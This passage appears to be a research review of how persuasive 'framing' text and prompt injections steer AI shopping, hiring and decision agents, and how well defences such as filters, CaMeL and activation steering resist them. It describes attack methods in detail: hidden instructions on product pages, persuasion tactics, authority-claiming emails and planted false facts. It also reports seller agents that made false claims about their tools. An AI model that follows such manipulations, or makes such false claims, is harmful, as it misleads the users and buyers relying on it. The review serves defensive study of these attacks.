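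The rules also made GPT-5.1 complete far fewer purchases. In the tests with an added item, it completed 53% of the purchases with only a warning and 9% with the rules. Of the runs that got far enough to see the item, all failed with only a warning, while with the rules the agent avoided the item in 89%. A user would rather have no order than a wrong one, but an agent that completes so few purchases isn't much use as a shopper. The study had no condition without a warning, so it can't show how the agents would behave by default.

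### Persuasion attached to a request

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, used persuasion to make prompt injections more effective. They placed text in copies of sites such as Gmail, LinkedIn and Amazon, always with a button or link that the attacker wanted the agent to click. Six models clicked in 25% of 3,780 runs, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. The 25% is a rate for prompt injection, because every attack contained a request and many also used known tricks for overriding a model's instructions.

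The effects of different kinds of persuasion can still be compared, since the researchers combined each of seven persuasion principles with the same five technical methods and the same 18 tasks. Appeals to what other people do accounted for 18.1% of the 948 successes, and appeals to shared identity for 10.4%. Each principle appeared in 540 runs, so these shares correspond to success rates of about 32% and 18%. The choice of persuasive wording therefore mattered considerably when the content already included a request, but it doesn't follow that the wording would have influenced the agents without one.

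### Sellers and platforms together

These attacks involve one manipulator, but in a market every seller has the same motive, and the platform has its own. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* simulates six sellers of differing quality, a platform and a shopping agent. The agent scores each product by a formula,

appeal = (weight on quality × quality) − (weight on price × price) + bias,

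where the bias depends on the product's position, any badge, any decoy and how aggressively the seller has worked on its description. Sellers choose how much to manipulate and how much to bid for a good position. The platform chooses how far its ranking follows quality or bids. Both learn by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, and neither needs to understand the agent or communicate with the other.

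The simulation measures the buyer's benefit as the quality of the purchased product minus its price. Compared with an honest market, that benefit changed as follows.

| Who learns to exploit the agent | Change in the buyer's benefit |
|---|---|
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Both | −37.1% |

If the separate effects added up, the joint loss would be 27.0 − 9.6 = 17.4%. The rest of the loss comes from their interaction, because the platform sells the prominent positions and a seller in one gains more from a persuasive description. When the platform ranked by quality, manipulation helped buyers, because better sellers earned higher margins and could afford more of it.

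Several of these results depend heavily on the assumptions. The formula multiplies the effect of a description by the visibility of its position, so it partly builds in the result that ranking and wording reinforce each other. The benefit from sellers acting alone requires good products to be more profitable than bad ones. Position causes most of the harm, 29.4% by itself, but in the mock shops described earlier some recent language models had no clear preference for position. The simulation didn't include a language model. It explains well how harm could arise without any agreement between the parties, but it is a poor basis for predicting how much harm would occur.

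*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) ran a market in which real AI agents bought and sold data tools, programs that fetch information from Amazon or Instagram. The researchers first ran every tool to find out which questions it could answer. The buyers, two current coding agents, chose among ten tools using only short descriptions. Seller agents rewrote those descriptions over many rounds. The researchers instructed them only to get their tool selected more often, and didn't tell them to exaggerate or to be truthful.

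Sellers built on all five models claimed more and more for their tools, including data the tools mostly failed to return. Buyers still found capable tools with four of the models. Sellers built on the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged 4.7 claims per Amazon description that contradicted their own evidence, while no other model's sellers averaged more than 0.8. The Gemini sellers also copied each other until their descriptions looked alike. Buyers then chose largely by position in the list, and the share of Amazon questions they got answered fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from random choice.

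The harm came from false facts, which buyers had no way to discover because each session ended when the buyer picked a tool. An agent that could try a tool, see it fail and pick another would do better. More worryingly, a vendor could mislead other people's agents without intending to, merely by asking a model to improve its listing.

### When every seller attacks

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024), attacked search assistants already in public use. They put up web pages for fictitious cameras and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to recommend one. A camera with a hidden instruction on its page was 2.5 times as likely to be recommended as a comparable rival. Against real cameras from established brands, the attack raised the fictitious camera's recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the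 real ones. Most of the requests told the assistant to search the researchers' own domain, which guaranteed that it would see the pages.

The researchers then let more of the sellers attack. With four products on offer, each seller did better by attacking, whatever the others did, but when all of them attacked, they all got fewer recommendations than if none had. Claude 3 Opus, reached through the search service Perplexity, often refused to recommend any product after finding several attacks.

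That collective loss may not occur with framing content. A model can recognise four hidden commands and refuse to answer, but four warm descriptions of cameras give it no such reason to refuse. In Chu and Hou's market, where the attacks looked like advertising, the models kept recommending products. The famous brand regained its lead as more rivals copied the wording, receiving 55% of recommendations when three rivals used it and 75% when six did. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of this research, warns that tests with a single manipulator don't predict results once a technique is common, and recommends testing several levels of adoption.

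Making attacks less reliable may not deter them. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) models attacks between rivals as a repeated game and finds that capping the success rate does little to reduce the incentive to attack. This is presumably because a lower success rate also makes retaliation less damaging.

Nestaas and colleagues ran one test without instructions, using the descriptions of plugins, which are outside services that a chatbot can call. Ordinary praise didn't get a plugin chosen more often, but highly exaggerated claims about it or its competitors did. The researchers concluded that a defence against prompt injection might not stop this kind of manipulation.

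### Evidence from the live web

The best-documented attacks on the open web are prompt injections, and most of them seem to be weak. Khodayari and colleagues tested some of the injections they had collected by having 13 models summarise the pages, in 5,200 trials. The models followed the injections at most 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text, and between 0.2% and 1.1% of the time when the format preserved the page's structure. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, so most site owners apparently copied a known formula.

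Searching for typical commands can't measure how common framing content is, but surveys of dark patterns give a rough indication. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019) examined about 11,000 shopping sites and found 275 that pressured visitors with messages about other customers' activity or testimonials of uncertain origin. Shi and colleagues also cite a 2023 European Commission screening that found manipulative practices on 148 of 399 online shops. These designs target people, but an agent that visits the same shop will read the same messages. Agents must therefore encounter such content regularly, though the surveys don't show whether anyone wrote it for them.

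Companies have a motive to write for agents and some means of checking the results. *Agentic Share-of-Search* (2026) describes commercial services that track how often ChatGPT and Perplexity cite a brand. According to the paper, these services don't track individual products or show which change to a page made the difference, so they are poorly suited to testing the effect of a single sentence.

None of the studies described here documents a real purchase, hiring decision or review that someone deliberately changed with framing content alone. The real-world incidents that Korgul and colleagues list all involved instructions, such as directives in Reddit posts that misled Perplexity's browser and invisible text in emails that manipulated Google's Gemini. Manipulation through framing would be much harder to recognise, because the page would look like ordinary advertising and the agent's choice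 would look reasonable. Proving it would require running the same agent again without the content and finding evidence of what the content's author intended. The lack of a documented case is therefore weak evidence that nobody is doing it.

### Conditions that favour an attacker

An attacker is most likely to succeed when the options are nearly equal. In one hiring test, Tang, Zhang and colleagues widened the gap between the best candidate and the others from one of three criteria to two. With the narrow gap, false prestige lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 11.5 points and an irrelevant remark lowered it by 13.5. Accuracy stayed at 98% or higher with the wide gap, whatever text they added, and even a direct command had no effect. As with the tie-breakers in the mock shops, each error does the user little harm, but a seller may still gain a lot because competing products are often similar.

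A small shift in agents' decisions produces dependable income when the decisions are repeated many times. If a sentence raises Alder's chance of a sale from 50% to 55%, it probably won't change the outcome of a single order from the office manager. Across 10,000 purchases by similar agents, it adds about 500 sales. Repetition also lets the attacker learn what works. Detecting a 5-point shift with reasonable confidence takes roughly 1,600 trials of each version of the page, while a 20-point shift takes about 100. A marketplace seller can get that many trials from its sales records, but a company bidding for one contract or a person applying for one job can't.

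An attacker who knows the model can run those trials in private. Knowing the model matters because the wording that worked most often on GPT-4o mini failed almost completely on Claude. But attacks that work on a strong model may also work on others. In tests by Korgul and colleagues, attacks that succeeded on GPT-5 also worked on another model 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that succeeded on DeepSeek-R1. An attacker who can't identify the agent might therefore practise on the most resistant model available. All of those attacks included requests, however, and the mixed results for stories in *Bias Beware* suggest that framing content transfers less well.

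Finally, an attacker benefits when the user hasn't given specific requirements. In *Bias Beware*, Filandrianos and colleagues asked the models only for suggestions in a product category. In early trials, they found that when they added a constraint, such as a maximum price, the models sorted the products by it and largely disregarded everything else. They therefore left such constraints out of the main experiments, so their results describe how models behave when no user constraint limits the influence of the seller's description.

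## Why defences that look for instructions miss this

An operator who worries about manipulation will probably start with a defence against prompt injection, since dozens exist. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 41 papers that propose one. Eighteen of the defences work on the text that enters or leaves the model, seven train or monitor the model itself, and sixteen restrict what the agent can do. Most of the text and model defences use instruction detection, which means they find, remove or refuse instructions in untrusted content. Restrictions on actions limit the damage if the agent obeys an instruction anyway. Alder's page gets past all of these defences because it contains no instruction and the agent has permission to buy from Alder.

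### Filters that flag instructions

The simplest defence is a filter that checks each page or email before the agent reads it. The filter may be a small classifier trained on known injections or a second language model that looks for malicious intent. Either way, its designers assume that an attack looks different from ordinary content. That is true of a command to disregard other suppliers, but not of a street address, a $990 laptop or a story about a flood, all of which could have been on Alder's page before AI agents existed.

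In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested filters on text without the usual warning signs. They built 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in a single clause. One email in each pair claimed that the user's email assistant already had authority to act, while the other made no such claim and might say only that an automated reply would be fine. They measured how often each filter would rate a random email with the claim as more suspicious than a random email without it. Guessing would score 0.5. Meta's Prompt Guard scored 0.43, and its successor scored 0.59.

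The test is a little unfair, because a filter given only the email has no information about what the user has authorised. But a filter on Alder's page would likewise have no information about what the office manager values. OpenAI similarly argues that catching injections that resemble ordinary correspondence becomes as hard as catching a lie, often without the context that would expose it. Alder's page is even harder to catch, because every sentence on it may be true.

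### Ranking and marking text

Other defences leave the text in place and change how the model treats it. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the operator's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank any in third-party content. SecAlign trains a model to resist injected instructions. Spotlighting, which needs no training, puts markers around untrusted text, or replaces the spaces in it with a symbol, so that the model can tell which words came from outside. The sandwich defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

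All of these methods address the risk that a model will treat data as instructions. A model that reads Alder's page and gives weight to the flood story has treated the story as data. Even if it knows the story came from Alder, it can't tell from that how much the story should count.

Resistance to crude injections may not even carry over to subtler instructions. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared injections meant to produce a fixed outcome with injections meant to produce a small error in an otherwise normal answer, such as a workshop announcement that gives the starting time as 11 a.m. instead of 10. Each attacker had three attempts per task. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the fixed-outcome attacks succeeded on 3.2% of language tasks and the small-error attacks on 36.7%. Both kinds of attack contained instructions. Framing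 content contains none, so it is even further from what the model learned to refuse.

Such training can also make some decisions worse. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave a Llama model a user request that authorised it only to read and summarise email, but it replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority. The SecAlign version of the same model replied to 88.2%. The researchers suggest that the training may have taught the model to suppress certain patterns of text rather than to work out what its user allowed.

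### Planning before reading

Some defences don't depend on a model recognising anything. In CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, one model writes a plan from the user's request alone, before it can see any untrusted text. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't take actions. An ordinary program carries out the plan, records where each value came from, and checks each action against a policy. An injected command can't add a step, because the plan is already fixed. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard benchmark under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection within CaMeL's scope succeeded.

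For the laptop order, the plan might be to open both product pages, ask the reading model which laptop is better value, and order 40 from the supplier of that laptop. The reading model has to read Alder's page to answer. If the flood story changes its answer from Birch to Alder, the plan stays the same and the order still goes to a supplier the office manager named.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude text-to-text harms, in which untrusted text changes only the text that the model produces, from what they claim to prevent. Manipulating an agent that only recommends a laptop would fall within that exclusion. If the recommendation leads to an order, a strict policy could block any purchase where the choice of supplier depended on an untrusted page. But then the agent could never choose between suppliers by reading about what they sell.

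Asking the user to confirm the purchase, as OpenAI's browsing agent does, may not help much either. The office manager would see an order for 40 laptops at $37,600 from a supplier on the list, and nothing about it would look wrong.

### Definitions that go beyond instructions

Many researchers still define the threat by its instructions. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines indirect prompt injection as occurring when an agent follows instructions from an unauthorised source and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's objective. Alder's page falls outside this definition because it contains no instructions and buying laptops is the user's objective.

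Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, classify injections along nine dimensions, including the intended effect. Some injections change which actions the agent takes, for example by making it pay an invoice when the user wanted only a summary. Others keep the same actions but change their details or the final answer, for example by making the summary give the total as $50 when the invoice says $500. A defence that checks which tools the agent uses can stop the payment but not the false total. Alder's influence resembles the false total, because the agent places an order either way and only the supplier's name changes. However, Chang and colleagues classify injected instructions, so the page would fall outside their scheme.

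*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) defines an attack by authority instead of wording, so an attack need not contain an instruction. Outside content counts as an attack when it attempts to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer states in the evidence that the amount should be $1,074.99, which is an attack even if it is phrased as a plain statement. If the user had asked only why the buyer wanted a refund, a false claim of damage would be misinformation rather than an attack, because the buyer is the right source for that answer.

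### The task-tampering benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built 90 cases around this definition. The agent works as a company's assistant, a maintainer of a software project or a judge of marketplace disputes. The attacker has a legitimate role, such as vendor, contributor or buyer, and can write only where that role normally writes. The attacker tampers with the task already under way rather than introducing a new one. Every user request specifies what settles the disputed decision, so the agent has a way to get it right.

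For each case, the researchers wrote up to six kinds of planted text that would justify the same harmful result. The table shows average success rates across five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5, with no defence and with the DRIFT system's filter, which finds and deletes injections.

| What the text targets | Refund example | No defence | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | Issue a refund of $1,074.99 | 15.0% | 2.4% |
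| The rule for deciding | Policy adds the $175 repair cost | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| Consequences | A smaller refund will trigger a chargeback | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| Available options | The system can't process a smaller refund | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| What a record means | The $899.99 leaves out a repair allowance | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| Current facts | The authorised refund is $1,074.99 | 18.6% | 12.1% |

Without a defence, direct demands were neither the strongest nor the weakest attack. But in a closer look at two of the models, the filter completely removed 78 to 85% of the demands and only 26 to 34% of the texts that misstated current facts or the meaning of a record. The pattern remained when the researchers rewrote the attacks to be harder to detect.

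The next table compares the defences on all attacks, and on the same tasks with no attack present.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | 15.6% | 98.7% |
| Sandwich | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT, filter only | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| DRIFT, filter and plan checks | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| Progent, rules for each action | 15.4% | 74.9% |
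| ARGUS, evidence required for each action | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

When Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on a small Qwen model against injections that tried to redirect the agent, it cut their success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. It hardly helped in the task-tampering benchmark, because the harmful action was usually one that the task required, with a wrong amount or name. On the two models that Zhang and colleagues examined closely, Progent blocked 8 of 116 such actions. CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but the researchers' policies for it required amounts and recipients to come from trusted fields, which prevented most tasks from being finished.

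The planted texts behind these figures are mostly demands, or false statements that the agent could have checked against a record, so the figures don't measure framing content. The benchmark does show that a filter protects much less well once an attack reads like ordinary information, and all of Alder's page reads that way.

### Defences that score well by ignoring context

CaMeL's 13.3% is an extreme case of a wider problem. Wang, Li and colleagues found that, without a person's help, 34 of the 41 defences they reviewed can't support tasks in which the agent must decide what to do based on what it finds along the way. Examples include following a configuration file or acting on a condition it has to look up. The five benchmarks in their review didn't reveal this because the user's request already specifies everything the agent should do. A defence can therefore ignore all outside content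 and still score well on both security and usefulness.

The figure of 34 comes from reading papers, but the researchers also tested eight defences on GPT-4o-mini with tasks that did depend on context. Progent nearly eliminated attacks that made the agent use the wrong tool, but its usefulness score on ordinary tasks fell below 0.3 out of 1. It did little against attacks that corrupted a calculation or changed a detail such as an account number. Choosing a laptop from two product pages also depends on context, so a good score on the older benchmarks is weak evidence of how a defence would handle it.

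Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that some errors are unavoidable. Suppose an email says that the head of department has approved a travel refund, and the agent can't check. The agent sees the same text whether the claim is true or false, so its probability of paying, p, is the same in both cases. It pays a false claim with probability p and refuses a true one with probability 1 − p. These error rates add up to 1, so no policy can lower one without raising the other.

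That argument applies to claims that would matter if they were true, but not to Alder's street number. The number should have no effect on the choice whether or not it is true, so an agent could ignore it without choosing any worse.

### Is every product page an attack?

The authority-based definition works well for refunds, where a record settles the amount. It is harder to apply to a product page, because the user wants the page to influence the choice. Read literally, the definition covers every product page, since sellers try to influence a decision that belongs to the buyer. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by requiring the user's request to fix the decision or specify what resolves it. But the office manager asked only for better value, and no record shows which laptop that is. Under this condition, Alder's page isn't an attack, whatever it contains. The researchers exclude cases without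 a stated boundary from their benchmark, but say these may still count as prompt injection.

Manuel Cherep would instead separate attacks from nudges by whether the content was designed maliciously. He told Dolan that people often mistake sensitivity to nudges for an adversarial attack, but that nudges are part of everyday life for anyone who makes decisions. He expects nudges to remain even if developers can filter out attacks. Halimeh and colleagues likewise describe the nudges they tested as ordinary features of digital environments. A shop that lists two laptops has to put one first, and it has to choose some wording to report a repair rate.

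Cherep is right that a filter can't remove order or wording, though it could remove the flood story, which the page doesn't need. His distinction also depends on intent, which an agent can't determine from the text. Alder may have told the flood story for years, or it may have picked the story after testing twenty others on AI agents. The difference matters for deciding whether to blame Alder, but the agent should give the story the same weight either way.

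A better reply to the hard case is that a seller may supply facts without setting their weight. Zhang and colleagues use a similar rule in one of their simulated workplaces, where each outside party is authoritative only for its own information. Suppose each extra hour of battery life is worth w dollars per laptop to the office. Alder's laptop lasts three hours longer and costs $40 more, so it is better value if

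3w > 40,

which means that w must exceed about $13.33. Alder has the authority to state the price and the battery life. It has none over w, which depends on how the office works.

This division isn't exact, because one sentence can both supply a fact and change a weight. Buyers often learn what to care about from sellers. If Alder's page says that 14 hours of battery life covers a working day and a long train journey, an office manager whose staff travel might sensibly raise w.

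### Testing the decision instead of the text

The division between facts and weights leads to a criterion that doesn't depend on wording or intent. Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Decision*, write the correct decision as

D* = R(F),

where F is the facts of the case and R is the rule that the user's question sets. If a piece of outside text changes neither F nor R, then D* stays the same. An agent that decided correctly without the text and switches after reading it must therefore be wrong, and an observer can say so without judging the new answer on its merits. Wang, Chi and Jiang call a change of decision legitimate only if it results from an authorised source changing the facts. They call any other change manipulation.

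For Alder, this becomes an invariance test:

P(agent chooses Alder, page with the flood story) = P(agent chooses Alder, page without it).

The rule for updating odds gives the same answer, because the story contains no information about which supplier is better. The test depends only on the agent's choice, so Alder gains nothing by avoiding commands, and the story fails whether it is sincere or calculated.

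Wang, Chi and Jiang used this definition to attack Jev, the commercial decision model. They took 216 cases that Jev had decided correctly and added comments, labelled as external, that interpreted the existing facts without adding new ones. The comments reversed 34.7% of the decisions, or 30.1% when counting only comments that passed a separate model's check for new facts and other violations. On five other decision models, the comments reversed 47 to 67% of decisions. In an earlier study that they cite, explicit prompt injection steered only 1.8% of Jev's decisions. A model that rarely follows injected commands can therefore still be easily persuaded to change a correct answer. The attacker knew the right answer and could query the model up to 100 times per case, so the reversal rates overstate what a seller could do with one page and no feedback.

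The definition also changes how to read older results. An earlier attack on Jev had a higher raw success rate, but it added new facts in 99 of its 125 successes. Some of those changed decisions may have been correct given the new facts.

An agent can pass an invariance test and still be bad at its job. For example, an agent that always bought from Birch would pass. The test also misses lies, because a false claim about battery life changes the information the agent has.

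### Who decides which facts are relevant

The test's weakness is that someone must first decide that the difference between two pages is irrelevant. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) gives the example of a puzzle where an object's colour determines its role. Swapping the colours changes the problem, so a model that changes its answer hasn't failed a test of invariance to colour.

The same doubt applies to most of what Alder could write. The flood is irrelevant to value for money unless it suggests that the workshop is on a flood plain and may deliver late. The street address is irrelevant unless it affects shipping. A customer count should influence the agent a little, but the test can't show how much influence is too much. The $990 decoy changes the facts by adding a real option to the market, so the tester must argue separately that a worse laptop shouldn't affect the choice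 between the other two.

People disagree about such judgements even in controlled studies. Wang, Chi and Jiang had two annotators check 30 successes of the earlier attack for new facts and other violations. Thirteen were valid if both annotators had to reject a case to rule it out, but only four if one rejection was enough. Zhang and colleagues also found disagreement about authority. Their two annotators agreed on whether the request settled the decision against the attacker in 84.7% of the draft cases, a lower rate than for either of the other conditions for an attack.

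Ruling on content by its source avoids some of these judgments but creates other errors. Wang, Chi and Jiang define a change of decision as illegitimate if an outside comment caused it, even when the comment points out a real mistake. They recommend sending such comments through an authorised reviewer. That isn't possible for Alder's page as a whole, because the agent also learns the price and battery life from it.

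The office manager could specify in advance that only price, battery life and warranty count. Any shift in the agent's decision caused by the flood, the address or the decoy would then be an error. But the same rule would make it an error for the agent to consider a customer's report that the laptop overheats, which the office manager would certainly want to know about.

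## Tests of prompts, reasoning and training as defences

An operator who can't filter framing content out of a page can try to make the model less sensitive to it. The easiest way is to change the prompt. The operator can also let the model reason for longer. An operator who runs the model on their own machines can also train it further or edit its activations.

### Telling a model to ignore an anchor

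*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) uses questions from a game in which people predict everyday numbers. One question was what the temperature would be at a beer festival in Ottawa. The prompt gave the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F, and one person's prediction, either 60°F or 76°F. GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered each version of twelve such questions 30 times.

Lou and Sun then tried four changes to the prompt. The table shows the average anchoring index for the twelve questions, calculated from the differences they published.

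| Change to the prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Ignore the prediction | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Reason step by step | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| State general principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Review and correct the answer | 0.87 | 0.80 |

None of the changes helped noticeably. An index near 0.9 means that the model almost adopted one person's guess. A prediction is some evidence about the temperature, so giving it a little weight is reasonable, but the index should have been zero once the prompt included an instruction to ignore the guess. That instruction may have weakened its own effect by describing the prediction as an expert's, and both models are old.

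Lou and Sun had more success with GPT-4 when they showed it both predictions at once. On eight questions, the model's original estimate lay between the two predictions, and its new answer came close to that estimate. On the other four it did not. On one of these, GPT-4 answered 234,700 with no prediction and about 453,500 with both. A second number therefore cancels the first only if the two lie on opposite sides of a reasonable answer. An office manager could give a purchasing agent a low reference price to offset a high one from Alder, but would need to know roughly what the laptop should cost.

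Prompts have had mixed results against other kinds of steering too. In the hiring experiment, a long warning about decoys made no significant difference on average. WebDecept's detailed rules helped against pop-ups but hardly at all against inflated totals.

### Asking for several estimates

People sometimes judge more accurately when they make several guesses and average them. Jhang tested whether this also works for language models. Six model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, gave either a single number or five estimates with weights adding up to 1. The weighted average of the five served as the answer.

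| Bias | What a biased model does | Effect of asking for five estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Follows a random number | Index fell from 0.95 to 0.34 in Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b |
| Hindsight | After learning an outcome, overstates how likely it had seemed | Gemini 3.8 Flash, at high reasoning, had understated it by 4.0 points; with five estimates it overstated it by 0.5 |
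| Doubting a known outcome | Gives an event less than 100% after learning that it happened | Error rose by 10.7 points in gpt-oss-120b and fell by 4.2 in Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Neglecting base rates | Gives too little weight to how common something is | Error rose by 1.0 point in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.6 in Qwen3-8B, and fell slightly in GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Conjunction error | Rates "A and B" as more likely than B alone | No confirmed change |
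| Status quo and defaults | Favours an option with a randomly assigned "current" or "preselected" label | No confirmed change |

The anchoring and base-rate results are descriptive because Jhang did not include those comparisons among the confirmed findings. Jhang had chosen 45 tests in advance, along with the smallest effect that would matter in practice. Only the rise in gpt-oss-120b's error clearly exceeded that minimum.

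A later experiment in the same study tested the kind of rewording that Alder could use for its repair rate. Suppose 60% of Alder's laptops come from a factory where 98% need no repair, and 40% come from one where 93% need none. One version of the problem would give these figures and ask what share of all the laptops need no repair. The answer is 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 93% = 96%. A second version would ask the same question but give the repair rates, 2% and 7%. Four models with reasoning switched off attempted pairs of problems like this, as well as problems about base rates. The table shows their average errors in percentage points.

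| What the prompt asked for | Error on base rates | Error on reworded problems | Gap between the two wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| One estimate after working through the arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights made the models less accurate on both kinds of problem. Averaging the same estimates without the weights changed the errors by less than 0.1 points, so the weighted averaging did not cause the loss of accuracy. The apparent benefit of weighted estimates on the reworded problems came mainly from one model, Gemma 4 26B, whose error fell by 31.5 points. The other three models' errors rose by an average of 2.8 points compared with asking for a single estimate.

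Working through the arithmetic completely removed the effect of wording, whereas step-by-step reasoning didn't help in Lou and Sun's tests. This is probably because the model can calculate the answer to the repair problem but not next Sunday's temperature. A purchasing agent could therefore protect itself against a flattering repair rate by converting both suppliers' figures to the same form, but that wouldn't help it decide how much three more hours of battery life are worth.

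### More reasoning in a grocery shop

Halimeh and colleagues tested whether reasoning protects agents from nudges when they operate a shop's interface. They used a larger and a smaller model from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with reasoning either switched off or set to high. Each agent chose one of two products in each of six grocery categories, which produced 21,600 choices. One group of agents saw a plain shop. A second group found one product in each category already selected, and a third saw a note that one product had the highest customer satisfaction in its category. The researchers varied which product the nudge favoured, so agents would choose the favoured product 50% of the time if the nudge had no effect.

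| Nudge | Chose the favoured product, no reasoning | Chose the favoured product, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Preselected default | 92% | 86% |
| Customer satisfaction note | 96% | 98% |

The changes look small because most agents followed both nudges anyway. High reasoning roughly halved the odds of accepting the default and raised the odds of accepting the note by about 70%.

Halimeh and colleagues explain the opposite changes by how the two nudges work. A default takes effect when the agent does nothing. An agent that compares the products may prefer the other one and click on it, so reasoning weakens the default. The satisfaction note works only if the agent takes it into account, so more reasoning can give it more influence. The air-fryer example from *DECEPTICON*, in which Gemini acted on a pop-up only when it had more room to reason, fits this explanation.

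The experiment doesn't test that explanation directly, and the averages combine very different results from different models. Without reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the default 84% of the time. With high reasoning it did so 48% of the time, so the default no longer had any effect. GPT-5.4-mini followed the satisfaction note 91% of the time without reasoning and 99% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always followed the note, so its rate could not rise. Larger models accounted for most of the drop in keeping defaults, and smaller models for most of the rise in following the note.

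Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning redirects an agent's susceptibility instead of reducing it. But both changes could be improvements. Customer satisfaction is evidence of quality, whereas a box that the shop has already ticked is very weak evidence, so a careful shopper choosing between two similar cartons of milk would ignore the tick and take the one that customers liked more. A better test would measure whether reasoning helps an agent give less weight to a satisfaction claim from a source with a reason to exaggerate, such as Alder writing about its own laptop. This experiment didn't vary who made the claim.

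### Rewriting 24,070 decisions

The most detailed attempt to make models resist framing edits their activations. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, first built a benchmark called FRAGILE from 24,070 decisions with two options each. The decisions cover moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between people's duties in different roles. Language models rewrote them in three ways:

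- Values: the description emphasises one value. For example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate".
- Time: one option's effects sound immediate and the other's sound distant.
- Vividness: an option becomes more concrete, so that "censor the post" becomes "hit censor, stopping it from spreading".

Each rewrite favoured the option the model had not originally chosen. Another model scored the rewrites on whether they kept the facts, and the researchers discarded those with low scores. They then measured the flip rate, the share of decisions that changed.

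Some of those changes may have been correct. Replacing "harmful ideology" with "a contested idea" removes the statement that the post is harmful. Another of the paper's example rewrites, which received full marks for quality, turns a disaster that "might" end civilisation into a certain one and makes the proposed sacrifice the only way to stop it. Timing can also be a relevant fact in medical triage, where the time rewrites flipped 55% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model.

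Paraphrases with no intended slant also flipped 11% to 23% of decisions on average. Vivid wording flipped no more than that, so only the value and time rewrites had a clear effect beyond that of paraphrasing.

### Removing framing from the activations

The defence, VALIGN, doesn't train the model. It makes three changes each time the model runs:

1. A system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request) tells the model to step back from how the options sound and let its core values guide it.
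2. The researchers ask the model which values it uses to make decisions, record its activations, and add a pattern derived from them to its activations in later decisions.
3. They find the four directions in which the time and vividness rewrites change the activations most, and remove whatever part of the activations lies along those directions.

If h is the list of activations after the second step and v₁ to v₄ are the four directions, each of length 1, the third step computes

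h′ = h − (h·v₁)v₁ − (h·v₂)v₂ − (h·v₃)v₃ − (h·v₄)v₄.

A hypothetical model with only two activations shows why this could work. Its activations are (3, 4) for the plain text and (7, 4) for the framed text, so framing changes only the first number. Removing the direction of that change gives (0, 4) in both cases, so the model can no longer respond to the difference, but it also loses anything else the first number represented.

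The table shows the flip rate before and after all three changes.

| Rewrite | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 39.9% → 12.8% | 36.3% → 31.5% | 47.2% → 32.5% |
| Time | 30.2% → 13.3% | 23.0% → 16.8% | 37.9% → 19.5% |
| Vividness | 17.4% → 13.4% | 8.6% → 6.4% | 14.0% → 11.3% |
| Average | 28.6% → 13.2% | 21.9% → 18.2% | 32.3% → 21.1% |

VALIGN helped every model, but it helped Llama much more than Mistral. Llama's rate for value rewrites fell below its 18.0% rate for the matching paraphrases. VALIGN may therefore have made Llama's answers more stable in general, rather than specifically reducing the effect of framing.

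A system prompt of the same kind gave part of the benefit without editing any activations. It lowered the average flip rate to 20.8% in Llama, 21.0% in Mistral and 22.0% in Qwen. For Qwen, that was nearly the whole improvement. The same sort of text worked much less well when placed before or after the question.

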